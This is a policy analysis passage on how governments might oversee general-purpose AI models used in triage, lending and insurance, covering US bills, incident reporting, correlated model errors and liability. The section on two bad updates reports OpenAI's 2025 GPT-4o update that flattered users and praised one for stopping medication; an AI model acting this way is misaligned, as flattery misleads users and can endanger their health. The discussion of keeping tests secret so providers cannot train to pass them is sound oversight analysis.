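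New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, will take effect on 1 January 2027 in an amended form close to California's law. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. The most interesting feature for a sector regulator is that the new oversight office will be inside the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises New York's state-chartered banks and insurers. If the department's examiners learned that several banks had trouble with the same model, they could tell colleagues who would be in regular contact with its developer. The Act doesn't require the new office to judge whether a model is suitable for lending.

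Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, finds signs of an emerging consensus on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. A bank examiner can learn from such a framework how the developer guards against cyberattacks, but it is unlikely to contain anything about using the model to read company accounts.

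### Three proposals in Congress

The federal proposals have changed quickly. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages called the Great American AI Act. In July they introduced a successor, the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists its main requirements, including model cards (short public descriptions of a model), independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, that version would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure for frontier models, but generally let states regulate how AI is deployed and used.

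Trahan released a revised version in November without Obernolte. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that it sets a federal minimum and adds a category of catastrophic risk for AI that improves itself. Two more proposals followed within weeks. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares all three. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws.

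The three proposals differ mainly in who tests models and what happens afterwards. FRONTIER relies on independent verification organisations and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also uses independent organisations, but developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. It would also require models to meet government safety standards and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. SAFE AI is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor. Most of its measures would not begin for 18 months.

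| Measure | What the government learns about a model | What a sector regulator gets |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force | Published safety framework, some risk summaries, critical incidents | Incident reports, if the state chooses to forward them |
| RAISE, from January 2027 | Published safety framework, incidents within 72 hours | An oversight office inside New York's financial regulator |
| FRONTIER, proposed | Findings of independent verifiers | No role in Hashim and colleagues' account |
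| MONITOR, proposed | Independent findings before release, as part of an approval | No role in Hashim and colleagues' account |
| SAFE AI, discussion draft | Results of the government's own tests | No role in Hashim and colleagues' account |

The Commerce regulator could still help the FDA or the bank agencies, particularly under SAFE AI. Government evaluators working inside a company would see a new model before any customer did, and they would have the old one to compare it with. If they ran both versions on a few hundred long documents, they might find the fault in the three-firm case before it reached a patient. But their mandate concerns public safety on a far larger scale, so they would need a reason to run that test, as well as legal permission to share the result. Congress could provide both with a short clause that let sector regulators propose tests and receive the findings. Adding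 one would be much easier while the bills are still drafts.

### Twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer

Most governments can't put evaluators inside an American AI company. Schwab and colleagues studied what twenty "AI middle-powers" have done instead. These economies influence how people use AI but host no developer of the most advanced models. The sample includes Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, the United Kingdom, France and Germany, as well as the EU as a separate jurisdiction.

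Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official gazettes, statute books and regulators' websites. They kept a law, guidance document, strategy or bill only if it defined general-purpose AI or a type of it, or addressed risks specific to such models. They then extracted each provision on assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting uses or capabilities, or reporting serious incidents, and recorded who had to act and whether anyone could enforce it. They also recorded when a thorough search found nothing on one of these subjects. AI tools helped with much of the extraction, and outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction.

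The team found 101 instruments containing 382 provisions. About a quarter of each (25 instruments and 97 provisions) were sectoral, meaning they governed one field such as finance, health or elections. Finance had the most provisions, with 21. Health had eight, all from Singapore.

Only 25 of the 97 sectoral provisions place a duty on a provider, and only four of those involve evaluating the general-purpose model itself. Three of the four come from Singapore's health authorities and the other from Britain's competition regulator, and none is enforceable. Financial regulators' guidance carries more force because they already supervise the firms it addresses. The researchers classed 15 of the 21 financial provisions as enforceable, even though all of them appear in guidance or similar documents. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates, for example, expects licensed institutions to have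 qualified outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year. The duty falls on the licensed institution, which then has to persuade the supplier to cooperate.

General AI laws have not filled the gap either. Only the EU and South Korea have a binding evaluation duty that applies to the model's developer, according to the paper's detailed findings, though its abstract counts only the EU. Elsewhere, governments have mostly published guidance or set up institutes that can test a model but can't order its developer to change it.

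These counts show how many provisions exist, not how demanding each one is. The selection rule also excludes sector laws that apply to AI without singling out general-purpose models, such as ordinary device law or Britain's model risk principles for banks. Those rules affect a triage app or a credit memo most, so a quarter probably understates how much of the work sector regulators do. The finding about reach is more reliable, because the older sector laws also mostly cover only the downstream firm.

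### Can a compliant model be unfit for triage?

Critics of the developer laws say they regulate the wrong harms. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) notes that the June federal draft did not directly cover most companies that deploy AI. Gizmodo quotes J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen, who objected that the draft did nothing about algorithmic discrimination or consumer fraud, both serious concerns for loan applicants.

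The three-firm case supports the critics. Suppose the provider has published a safety framework, tested whether the new version would help users with weapons, protected the weights from theft, given downstream firms an accurate account of the training data and maximum input, and reported every critical incident as California defines the term. The model can still lose the last line of a patient's message, and the provider may have broken none of these laws. A bank or device maker would be seriously mistaken to treat the provider's compliance as evidence that the model was fit for its product.

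Defenders can reply that a developer law shouldn't be expected to establish fitness, because fitness depends on the use. Suppose the model drops an important detail from one long document in 200. An insurer may find that acceptable if a claims handler reads the whole file anyway, but the triage maker can't, because the patient has nobody else to ask. A legislature that set one pass mark for both would either keep a useful tool from the insurer or approve a dangerous one for patients. The FDA's proposal to test the finished device follows the same reasoning.

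The reply is right about who should judge fitness, but the downstream firm still needs facts that only the provider can easily supply. Some of these facts don't depend on how the model is used, such as how often each version overlooks a fact near the end of a long document.

The EU could require providers to share such facts without passing another law. The AI Act lets the Commission amend the lists of required documentation as the technology develops, so it could add test results on long inputs to the documents that downstream firms receive. Advance notice of version changes would be at least as valuable, but the Commission might need new legislation to require it, because giving notice is an action rather than an item of documentation.

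## Who notices when one model fails in several sectors at once?

Advance notice of a new version helps only if someone then finds its faults. In the three-firm case the provider's tests missed the fault, so the first evidence would be a patient who stayed at home with chest pain, a loan that should have been refused and a claim that should have been paid. Only the patient's case would clearly have to be reported under existing rules, and the report wouldn't have to name the model.

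### Forty firms and one bad day

Suppose 40 firms each face a 1% chance of a serious failure on any given day. If their failures are independent, the chance that ten or more fail on the same day is

*P = Σ C(40, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99⁴⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 10 to 40*

where *C(40, k)* is the number of ways to choose *k* firms out of 40. This comes to about 6 in a trillion, or one day in more than 400 million years. Now suppose all 40 firms use one model and fail only when it does, on 1% of days. The chance that ten or more fail together is then 1%, which means three or four days a year.

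Each firm's own risk is 1% in both cases, so a supervisor who examines firms one at a time can't see the difference. Days without any failure are even more common with the shared model, at 99% of days compared with about two-thirds when firms fail independently.

Real firms fall in between, because each adds its own instructions, data and safeguards to the model. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) tested whether products built on one foundation model fail the same people. Sharing a model did not always make outcomes more alike, which surprised the researchers. The results depended heavily on how they adapted the model, and fine-tuning gave more varied outcomes than a lighter method that leaves the model itself unchanged.

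But even if the model accounts for only a tenth of each firm's 1% daily risk of failure, ten or more firms will fail together on about one day in 1,000, or roughly once every three years.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

Researchers call heavy reliance on one algorithm "algorithmic monoculture", after the practice of planting a single crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows mathematically that monoculture can do harm even without a sudden failure. Decision-makers who all adopt the same algorithm may make worse decisions as a group, even if that algorithm is the most accurate one for each of them alone.

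Firms can reduce this risk by using different providers. This works well against a bad update, because OpenAI can't change Google's model, but less well against the many mistakes that different companies' models share.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choices would have matched a third of the time. In a second set, of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some agreement beyond chance is to be expected, since one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. But the more accurate models, which banks and device makers will naturally prefer, shared more of their errors, even when different companies had made them.

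Newer models show much the same pattern. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) measured the correlation between models' errors, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that two models fail on exactly the same questions. Among 15 recent models, it averaged 0.53 for pairs from the same provider and 0.46 for pairs from different providers. On a harder test, the two averages were nearly equal (0.40 and 0.38). Chen also gave 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2% of the test, though 17 is a small number to base a rate on.

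A correlation can be turned into a number of shared mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the probability that two models both make an error as

*p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)]*

where *p₁* and *p₂* are their error rates and *ρ* is the correlation. Suppose two banks' assistants each miss a breached loan condition in 2% of files. If the errors were independent, both would miss it in one file in 2,500. In the paper's tests of 15 downloadable models, the correlation averaged 0.36 within a model family and 0.26 across families. At 0.26, both assistants would miss the condition in about one file in 180. That is a real improvement on two identical assistants, which would both miss it in one file in 50, but it is still 14 times the rate for independent errors.

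In the tests, pairing models from different families only slightly reduced the share of false statements that both models accepted, from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the models' judgements, the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Each model's accuracy mattered more than whether the two were related.

A firm that uses other models to check the first one has the same problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine models marking the same answers carried about as much information as two independent judges. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

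The results vary a lot with the task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) measured how far models' answers deviated on 62 tasks, rather than forecasting errors, and found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini. Studies also disagree about whether better models are more alike. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that the stronger models' programming failures were less similar to those of other models.

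A firm that wants variety should therefore measure it on its own task instead of counting providers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) offers one method. It compares 38 models by how well a file-compression program can compress pairs of their answers together, which indicates how much structure the answers share. Groups of five models chosen to differ on this measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than other equally capable groups, a useful gain that still leaves most of the errors in place.

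### Two bad updates

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-4o behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the fault to several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One of them rewarded the model during training for the kind of answer that users gave a thumbs-up.

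OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy. It launched the update without announcing it in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. By Sunday, three days after the rollout began, early usage and user feedback had shown that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the old version on Monday. The restoration took about a day.

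*Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, repeats a CNN report that a user told ChatGPT about stopping their medication and it replied that it was proud of them. A triage app on the same version might have been just as agreeable to a patient who hoped to avoid hospital. But the update went to ChatGPT, so a firm that had pinned an earlier version would have kept that version.

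OpenAI caught this fault within days partly because users could see it in ordinary conversations. The fault in the three-firm case is much harder to see, because a reader has to know what the model left out.

The CrowdStrike outage was even easier to notice. On 19 July 2024 the security company sent a defective update to software that protects Windows computers, and 8.5 million of them crashed, according to FStech's *FCA tells financial firms to increase operational resilience after CrowdStrike chaos*. Airlines cancelled flights, hospitals postponed appointments and some banks lost access to their systems. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in under 80 minutes, but staff had to repair many machines by hand.

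Several authorities responded, mostly within their own fields. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which works across industries, issued public alerts. The Department of Transportation investigated why Delta Air Lines took so long to recover, and a House subcommittee questioned a CrowdStrike executive that September. In Britain, the FCA studied how financial firms had coped. Its *CrowdStrike outage* reports that the effect varied from firm to firm, no sector the FCA regulates was hit harder than the others, and consumers suffered minimal harm.

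The computers crashed at almost the same time, and CrowdStrike identified its own update as the cause the same day, so nobody had to combine reports from hospitals and banks to find it. Investigators get neither kind of help when a model drops the last line of a message.

### Where the three firms' reports would go

The triage tool's maker has the clearest duty. Under FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, a manufacturer must report when it learns that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to one if it happened again, even if no one was harmed. But the maker can only report what it learns about, and a patient who got worse at home may blame the illness rather than the tool.

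The FDA's report form has a box for the device's model number but none for the language model inside the device. The agency puts manufacturers' reports into one searchable database, where an analyst could find every report about this triage app but not every report about devices that share its language model.

The bank probably has nothing to report. A 2021 US rule covers computer incidents that materially disrupt or degrade a bank's operations, or are reasonably likely to. An assistant that writes fluent but incomplete memos doesn't disrupt operations. The EU's DORA also focuses on major incidents. If the loans go bad, the losses will appear in the bank's accounts a year or two later, but the accounts won't show what wrote the memos.

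Many American states require insurers to report cybersecurity events, under laws based on an NAIC model law. These events are mainly cases of unauthorised access to an insurer's systems, so the provider's update probably wouldn't count, because the provider was entitled to change its own model. Claimants the insurer refused can complain to the state insurance department, and the NAIC compiles these complaints nationally by company and reason. But claimants usually know only that their claim was refused, so their complaints won't mention a language model.

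The AI Act looks better suited because it covers every sector. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists "significant drops in accuracy" among the malfunctions that can lead to a reportable incident. National authorities must also report every serious incident to the Commission, which could in principle spot a pattern across sectors.

But none of the three firms would normally file a report on this fault. Medical device makers report under the Act only when an incident breaches laws that protect fundamental rights, because device law already covers deaths and injuries. The bank's and the insurer's tools aren't high-risk, so the reporting duty doesn't apply to them. The duty also won't start before December 2027, like the other high-risk rules.

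Even a complete set of reports would be hard to sort by model. The European Commission's draft form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has fields for the AI system's name and software version but none for a general-purpose model inside it. A careful firm could name the model when it describes the cause. The draft guidance covers the Commission's own role in one line, about an alert system for other authorities.

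The evidence may also disappear. After a serious incident, the maker of a high-risk system must tell the authorities before altering it in a way that could affect the investigation. This rule doesn't bind the model provider, which could replace the hosted model the next day.

The provider of a systemic-risk model reports serious incidents to the AI Office on a separate form, which the Commission issued in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The AI Office learns from this form whose model was involved. But the provider sees only the patient's message and the model's reply, so it won't know that the patient later had a heart attack unless the maker of the triage tool or someone else tells it.

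The table compares these channels. The deadlines for devices come from FDA's *21 CFR 803.10* (2014), those for high-risk AI from Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the law, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and those for the most powerful models from act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

| Report | Who receives it | Deadline | Is the general-purpose model named? |
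|---|---|---|---|
| US medical device | FDA | 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent | No box for it |
| US bank | The bank's main federal regulator | 36 hours | No set form |
| EU bank or insurer, under DORA | Its financial supervisor | First notice within 24 hours | Not specifically |
| US insurer, under the NAIC's model law | State insurance commissioner | 72 hours | Not specifically |
| High-risk AI system, AI Act | National authority, then the Commission | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the most widespread harm | No field in the draft form |
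| Systemic-risk model, AI Act | AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Yes, by its own provider |
| Frontier model, California | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | By its developer, but the law doesn't ask for a version |
| Frontier model, New York, from 2027 | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | By its developer |

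The two state laws would not cover the three-firm fault either, because they address far larger disasters. No authority in the table receives reports from American hospitals, banks and insurers together. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor covers every sector, and the Commission wants its own reporting to align with it. But the monitor relies on news coverage, which rarely includes faults as small as a missing line in a credit memo.

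### Forty weak signals

Combining reports would make a shared failure much easier to notice. Suppose 40 firms in several sectors each have a product that uses the same model, and each product normally attracts one complaint a month about missing information. A bad update doubles the rate to two. If a firm investigates only when it receives at least four complaints in a month, it has about a 14% chance of investigating in the first month. Five or six of the 40 firms would investigate, and each would probably begin with its own software, as the three firms did.

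Someone who could see all the complaints would count about 80 instead of the usual 40. The odds that such a jump would happen by chance are far below one in a million. To spot the jump, one organisation would have to receive all the complaint records, and every record would have to include the model and version. Firms would also have to know which model they use, and they may not if they buy it through a software vendor.

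Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that if every employer hired with the same algorithm, discrimination might be easier to detect and remove, because the results would trace back to a single source. The same could be true of a shared language model if someone could see the results from every sector.

Hedden and Raghavan also argue that critics exaggerate the harm of monoculture, but their main reason doesn't apply to medicine. When the number of jobs is fixed, a shared algorithm changes who is left out but not how many people are. The number of heart attacks that triage apps miss isn't fixed in this way.

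### Windows never had its own regulator

One could reasonably see a general-purpose model as just another shared component, like Windows. Hospitals, banks and airlines have run Windows for decades, and governments have managed without a regulator for operating systems. Sector regulators hold their own firms responsible, and Microsoft has strong commercial reasons to fix its product. Even the CrowdStrike outage, one of the largest software failures ever, did little lasting harm to British financial consumers.

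The comparison with Windows leaves out how people find out about a failure. When Windows crashes, a nurse sees a blank screen and can report it. When the model behind a triage app fails, the patient may not notice, because the app still gives a calm, grammatical answer. The language model may also write all of the advice, while Windows usually doesn't affect what the advice is.

Conventional software also has a shared record of its security flaws. Since 1999, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalogue has assigned numbers to publicly known flaws. Its entries identify the affected products and versions, so a hospital and a bank can tell that they have the same problem even though they answer to different regulators. There is no equally established list for AI model faults such as losing the end of a long message.

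The history of Windows therefore counts more against creating a new regulator than against keeping a shared record of faults. The catalogue of software flaws began at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, and didn't need a new law. A similar list for general-purpose models could start the same way, but banks are much less keen to publicise their bad credit memos than security researchers are to publish the flaws they find.

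## Who should oversee the model: sector regulators, a model regulator or both?

Even with a shared list of faults, someone would still have to decide whether a model is good enough to use and make the provider repair it. Some researchers and officials would leave those jobs to the regulators that already supervise devices and banks, while others would create a regulator for the model. As a compromise, one body could test the model and each sector's regulator could decide what the results mean for its own firms. Courts and contracts can also put pressure on a provider without a new regulator.

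### The case for leaving it to the sectors

Wang and colleagues want regulators to focus on how people use AI systems and the consequences of that use, and to regulate the technology itself only as a last resort. As a warning, they cite EU law on genetically modified crops, which covers plants altered with one laboratory technique, recombinant DNA. Seed producers turned to another method, which uses chemicals or radiation to cause random genetic changes and may be just as risky. A rule that applies only above a certain amount of training computation could likewise push developers towards smaller models that do the same harm.

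They also doubt that anyone can learn much by testing a general-purpose model on its own, for roughly the same reasons that the FDA prefers to test the finished device. The fault in the three-firm case is an exception, because a model that loses details near the end of a long text does so in triage, lending and insurance alike. A tester could measure that problem without knowing anything about medicine or lending.

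Wang and colleagues would accept a rule on the technology if three conditions hold: rules on uses are impractical for the risk; the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology; and the rule's benefits outweigh its harms. A duty to test each new version for lost details could arguably meet all three, because testing is cheap and no single firm sees enough errors to find the fault. Full government approval of every model would be less likely to meet the last condition.

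Britain's financial regulators also prefer to work through the firms they supervise. Breeden told Parliament that the PRA had made sure its existing rules were "flexible, outcomes-focussed and effective", and that industry had welcomed this approach. The evidence that industry welcomed it is the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), published in February, which covers three meetings the Bank held in late 2025, one with smaller and UK-focused banks, one with global banks and one with insurers. Most participants saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI. Their view is useful because they know where the current rules get in their way, but firms telling their supervisor that they like flexible rules is poor evidence that those rules protect customers.

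Relying on sector rules is difficult because a regulator can demand from a bank only what the bank can get from its supplier. *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move* (Engler, 2022) proposes a drastic solution. A provider that wants to sell its model for high-risk uses, such as medicine or finance, would have to give the downstream firm the model, along with documentation of its data and training. The firm could then test the model as much as it liked and would bear full responsibility for the product. Regulators would have one company to deal with, and legislators wouldn't need to define a general-purpose model.

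This would solve the triage maker's version problem. But providers keep their strongest models on their own servers for commercial reasons, and now for security reasons too. If every small device company held a copy, the model would be much easier to steal. Engler concedes that moving models around would probably make misuse slightly worse. The triage maker would get most of the same benefits from a frozen copy on a cloud host's servers, which it could test freely but not download. But every device maker using that copy, including the triage maker, would still have to do all the testing itself.

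### How a weak rule can lower safety

Rules on the downstream firm may also change what the provider does. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses game theory to study a developer of a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts the model for one market. The regulator first sets a minimum level of safety for the developer's model, the finished product or both. The developer then decides how much to invest in safety and performance. The specialist builds on the result and sells the product, and the two companies share the revenue.

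In the paper's basic example, they split the revenue equally, and investments in safety and performance don't affect each other's cost. The safety part can therefore stand alone. If the developer brings safety to *β₀* and the specialist raises it to *β₁*, their profits from safety are:

*Developer: ½β₁ − β₀²*

*Specialist: ½β₁ − (β₁ − β₀)²*

Each company receives half the revenue from a safer product but pays the full cost of its own contribution to safety. Each increase in that contribution costs more than the last, so without regulation each company contributes only 0.25 and the product's safety reaches 0.50.

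Now suppose the regulator requires the finished product to reach a safety level of 0.40 and requires nothing of the developer. The product's safety then falls from 0.50 to 0.40, because the developer earns more by not investing. If it keeps contributing 0.25, it earns ½ × 0.50 − 0.25², or about 0.188. If it contributes nothing, it earns ½ × 0.40, or 0.200, because the specialist, which would prefer to stop at 0.25, must raise the product to 0.40 by law.

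The table works out this example under several rules.

| Minimum for the developer's model | Minimum for the finished product | Developer contributes | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit from safety | Specialist's profit from safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| None | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| None | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.300 | −0.060 |
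| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.185 | 0.213 |
| 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.215 | 0.103 |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.210 | 0.210 |

A minimum of 0.60 on the product alone raises safety, but the specialist does all the safety work and stays in the market only because it also earns money from performance. With minimums of 0.30 and 0.60, the product is just as safe and both companies earn more than they would without regulation. Each was willing to invest more if it could trust the other to do the same, and the law requires both to do so. But a rule on both companies can still backfire if it is too weak, as the fifth row shows.

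A minimum for the finished product can backfire only when it is below the level the companies would have reached anyway. In this example, if the developer has no minimum of its own, minimums between 0.375 and 0.50 backfire. Laufer and colleagues prove that such a range exists whenever costs follow a quadratic formula like this one and both companies would invest in safety and performance without regulation. Such a range also appeared in simulations in which the companies negotiated how to split the revenue.

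The result depends on several assumptions. The developer moves first and correctly predicts the specialist's response. Customers pay more for a safer product, so companies would provide some safety voluntarily, and that safety could be lost. The regulator can measure safety on a single scale and punish any shortfall. Most importantly, the specialist can make up for any safety the developer leaves out.

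The last assumption fits the triage device poorly. Its maker can add safeguards around the model, but it can't retrain a hosted model to read the last line of a message. If the provider did too little safety work, the maker might have to leave the market, and the provider would lose some revenue. But the provider has thousands of other customers and is unlikely to redesign its safety work around a rule for medical devices. The FDA probably demands more safety from a high-risk device than the market would deliver anyway, so its demands aren't weak in the paper's sense.

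American banking looks more exposed, because banks are large customers and their supervisors' model guidance doesn't cover generative AI. But nobody has shown that a provider has cut its safety work in response to a rule on banks. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer says the model doesn't measure any existing law. He compares the mechanism to a rule that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but places no requirements on their suppliers, who may then relax their own checks. The result is a good reason to ask how a provider will respond when a regulator tightens the rules on its customers, but it can't reliably predict that response.

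### Approving the model before release

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) makes the most detailed case for a regulator that approves models. It draws on interviews with 20 experts and compares foundation models to the FDA's riskiest class of medical devices, such as implanted pacemakers. The institute finds that the models are at least as complex as those devices and that their potential risks are just as severe.

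It proposes that a developer should have to show that a foundation model is safe before releasing it. Outside auditors would test the model, and the regulator could examine the evidence directly and order companies to restrict or withdraw a harmful model. The institute suggests this may require a new upstream regulator. Sector agencies would still review and approve particular uses according to risk. The triage device would therefore go through two approvals, one for the model and one for the product.

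Such a regulator could order the provider to stop offering the new version, a power that was missing in the three-firm case. The institute also proposes that companies tell users which foundation model a product uses, and report incidents and near misses along the whole supply chain. Both measures would make it easier to trace a bad credit memo and a missed heart attack to the same model.

It is less certain that the regulator would have caught the fault before release. The new version scored better than the old one on the provider's tests, and an examiner using similar tests would have approved it. The institute acknowledges that the FDA mostly judges products in narrow contexts and that a general-purpose model would need new, exploratory kinds of testing.

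Approval would also delay repairs. Suppose a triage app gives dangerous advice to five patients a day, and the provider has a new version that would cut this to one. A 90-day review would mean about 360 more patients receiving dangerous advice. A regulator could let urgent fixes through quickly, but someone would still need time to check that the fix didn't break anything else.

Supporters of approval also have to explain who would do the work. The institute says the regulator would need funding on a similar scale to aviation or nuclear regulators. When it wrote, Britain's Civil Aviation Authority had revenue of £140 million and more than 1,000 staff, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation had about £90 million and 700 staff. Few people understand the largest models well, and many of these experts work for the companies the regulator would supervise. The regulator might come to adopt those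 companies' views, a problem known as regulatory capture. High compliance costs could also protect the largest providers from smaller competitors.

The institute's remedies are compulsory industry fees, independent experts from universities and government, and lighter requirements for small companies. The experts would help most, because they could challenge the regulator's judgement in public. Fees solve the budget problem but may not make the regulator much more independent of industry. The FDA already gets nearly half its budget from fees, and critics have long complained that this brings it too close to the companies it regulates.

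Rules on providers can also hurt the firms that depend on them. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, expect governments will need to make upstream developers reduce the risks from other companies' modifications. But they warn that upstream developers might respond by restricting modifications too much. A provider held responsible for every fine-tuned version could forbid medical fine-tuning, and the triage maker would lose a useful way to improve its product.

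### Test once and decide by sector

A central body could test models without approving them. It would look for weaknesses that matter in many products and pass the results to sector regulators, which would decide whether those weaknesses are acceptable for their own firms. The body would need much less authority than one that approves models. It would also make better use of scarce experts, because the FDA, the bank agencies and 50 state insurance departments can't all hire a team that understands language models but could share one.

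Sector regulators would have to supply some of the tests. The FDA might provide 600 long patient messages with an alarming symptom in the last line, and a bank supervisor might provide loan files with a breached condition at the back. The laboratory would run the old and new versions of the model on both sets before release. A computer could do much of the marking, because the test writers would know which fact each answer must contain. The laboratory would have to keep the tests secret, or a provider could train its model to pass them.

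AI safety institutes are the obvious candidates for this work, since they test advanced models and Britain's already works with the Bank of England. The American institute set up a taskforce with other government bodies in November 2024, but it focused on national security. Its founding members included the National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, but not the FDA or any bank regulator. Apart from the EU's AI Office, public bodies that test models also generally lack the power to make a provider change anything.

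With two bodies involved, each may assume the other is dealing with a problem, and a provider might have to answer the same questions twice. Governments could avoid much of this by giving the laboratory the questions that don't depend on the use, such as how often a version of the model loses facts in long documents, and leaving fitness for triage or lending to the sector regulator. They would still have to decide who can order the provider to fix the model. If nobody can, the FDA could keep a device off the market, but the fault would remain in every other product built on the model.

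Minimum standards for providers would be a lighter alternative. At the Bank of England's roundtables, firms complained that contract talks with AI suppliers were slow because some suppliers knew the rules on banks and insurers better than others. Several participants suggested that the Bank could bring financial and technology companies together to agree minimum standards for AI providers serving the sector. The Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2025) record that a working group had already listed the need for minimum standards and outside assurance among its main concerns, along with disruption from model updates.

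The Bank's summary doesn't say what the standards would contain. The most useful ones for the credit-memo assistant would probably be these:

- the provider gives notice before it changes a model, and says what it tested;
- the old and new versions run side by side long enough for customers to compare them;
- the provider tells every affected customer when it finds a serious fault.

Sector rules could then build on the standard. The PRA might let a bank rely on a provider's tests for long documents if an independent body had checked them, and expect the bank to test only its own use. Some participants thought the market would eventually produce such standards, though firms would lose opportunities while they waited. They also expected switching providers to become harder as AI agents spread through a firm's main processes. If so, banks will have less bargaining power later than they do now.

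A provider with the best model can ignore a voluntary standard. A group of large banks would be harder to ignore than one bank, and a supervisor could add pressure by asking any bank that bought from a non-compliant provider to explain why. The standard also has to require more than providers already do. Otherwise, supervisors might ask banks to do less checking and get nothing in return.

### Models with no supplier to supervise

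Regulating a model through its provider is harder when anyone can download the weights. In 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the full weights of its Kimi K3 model. A device maker in Ohio can download such a model and run it for years without contacting the developer again. An American model regulator would have no practical way to make Moonshot fix a fault, and even a cooperative developer couldn't recall the downloaded copies.

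A sector regulator is better placed here because it can still inspect the device maker and take its product off the market, and the maker has a fixed version to test.

A central laboratory would also be more useful than an approval authority. It could download the same weights, test them without permission and publish the results. These would apply to every unmodified copy but be less reliable for fine-tuned ones, so a firm that fine-tuned the model would have to repeat the tests. The laboratory couldn't warn users directly unless firms registered which model they used, but it could tell the FDA, which could ask the manufacturers it regulates whether they use the model.

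### Who pays when a patient is hurt

Courts can influence providers without testing anything, by making them pay for harm. The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for a limited set of injuries caused by defective products, even if the manufacturers were not careless. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law. Some will miss that deadline. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reported on 4 December that the Austrian government had not yet sent its bill to parliament.

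Older products stay under the 1985 rules. But a substantial modification or update can bring one under the new rules, according to the legal blog Product Law Perspective (2026). A major new version of a hosted model might count as such a modification.

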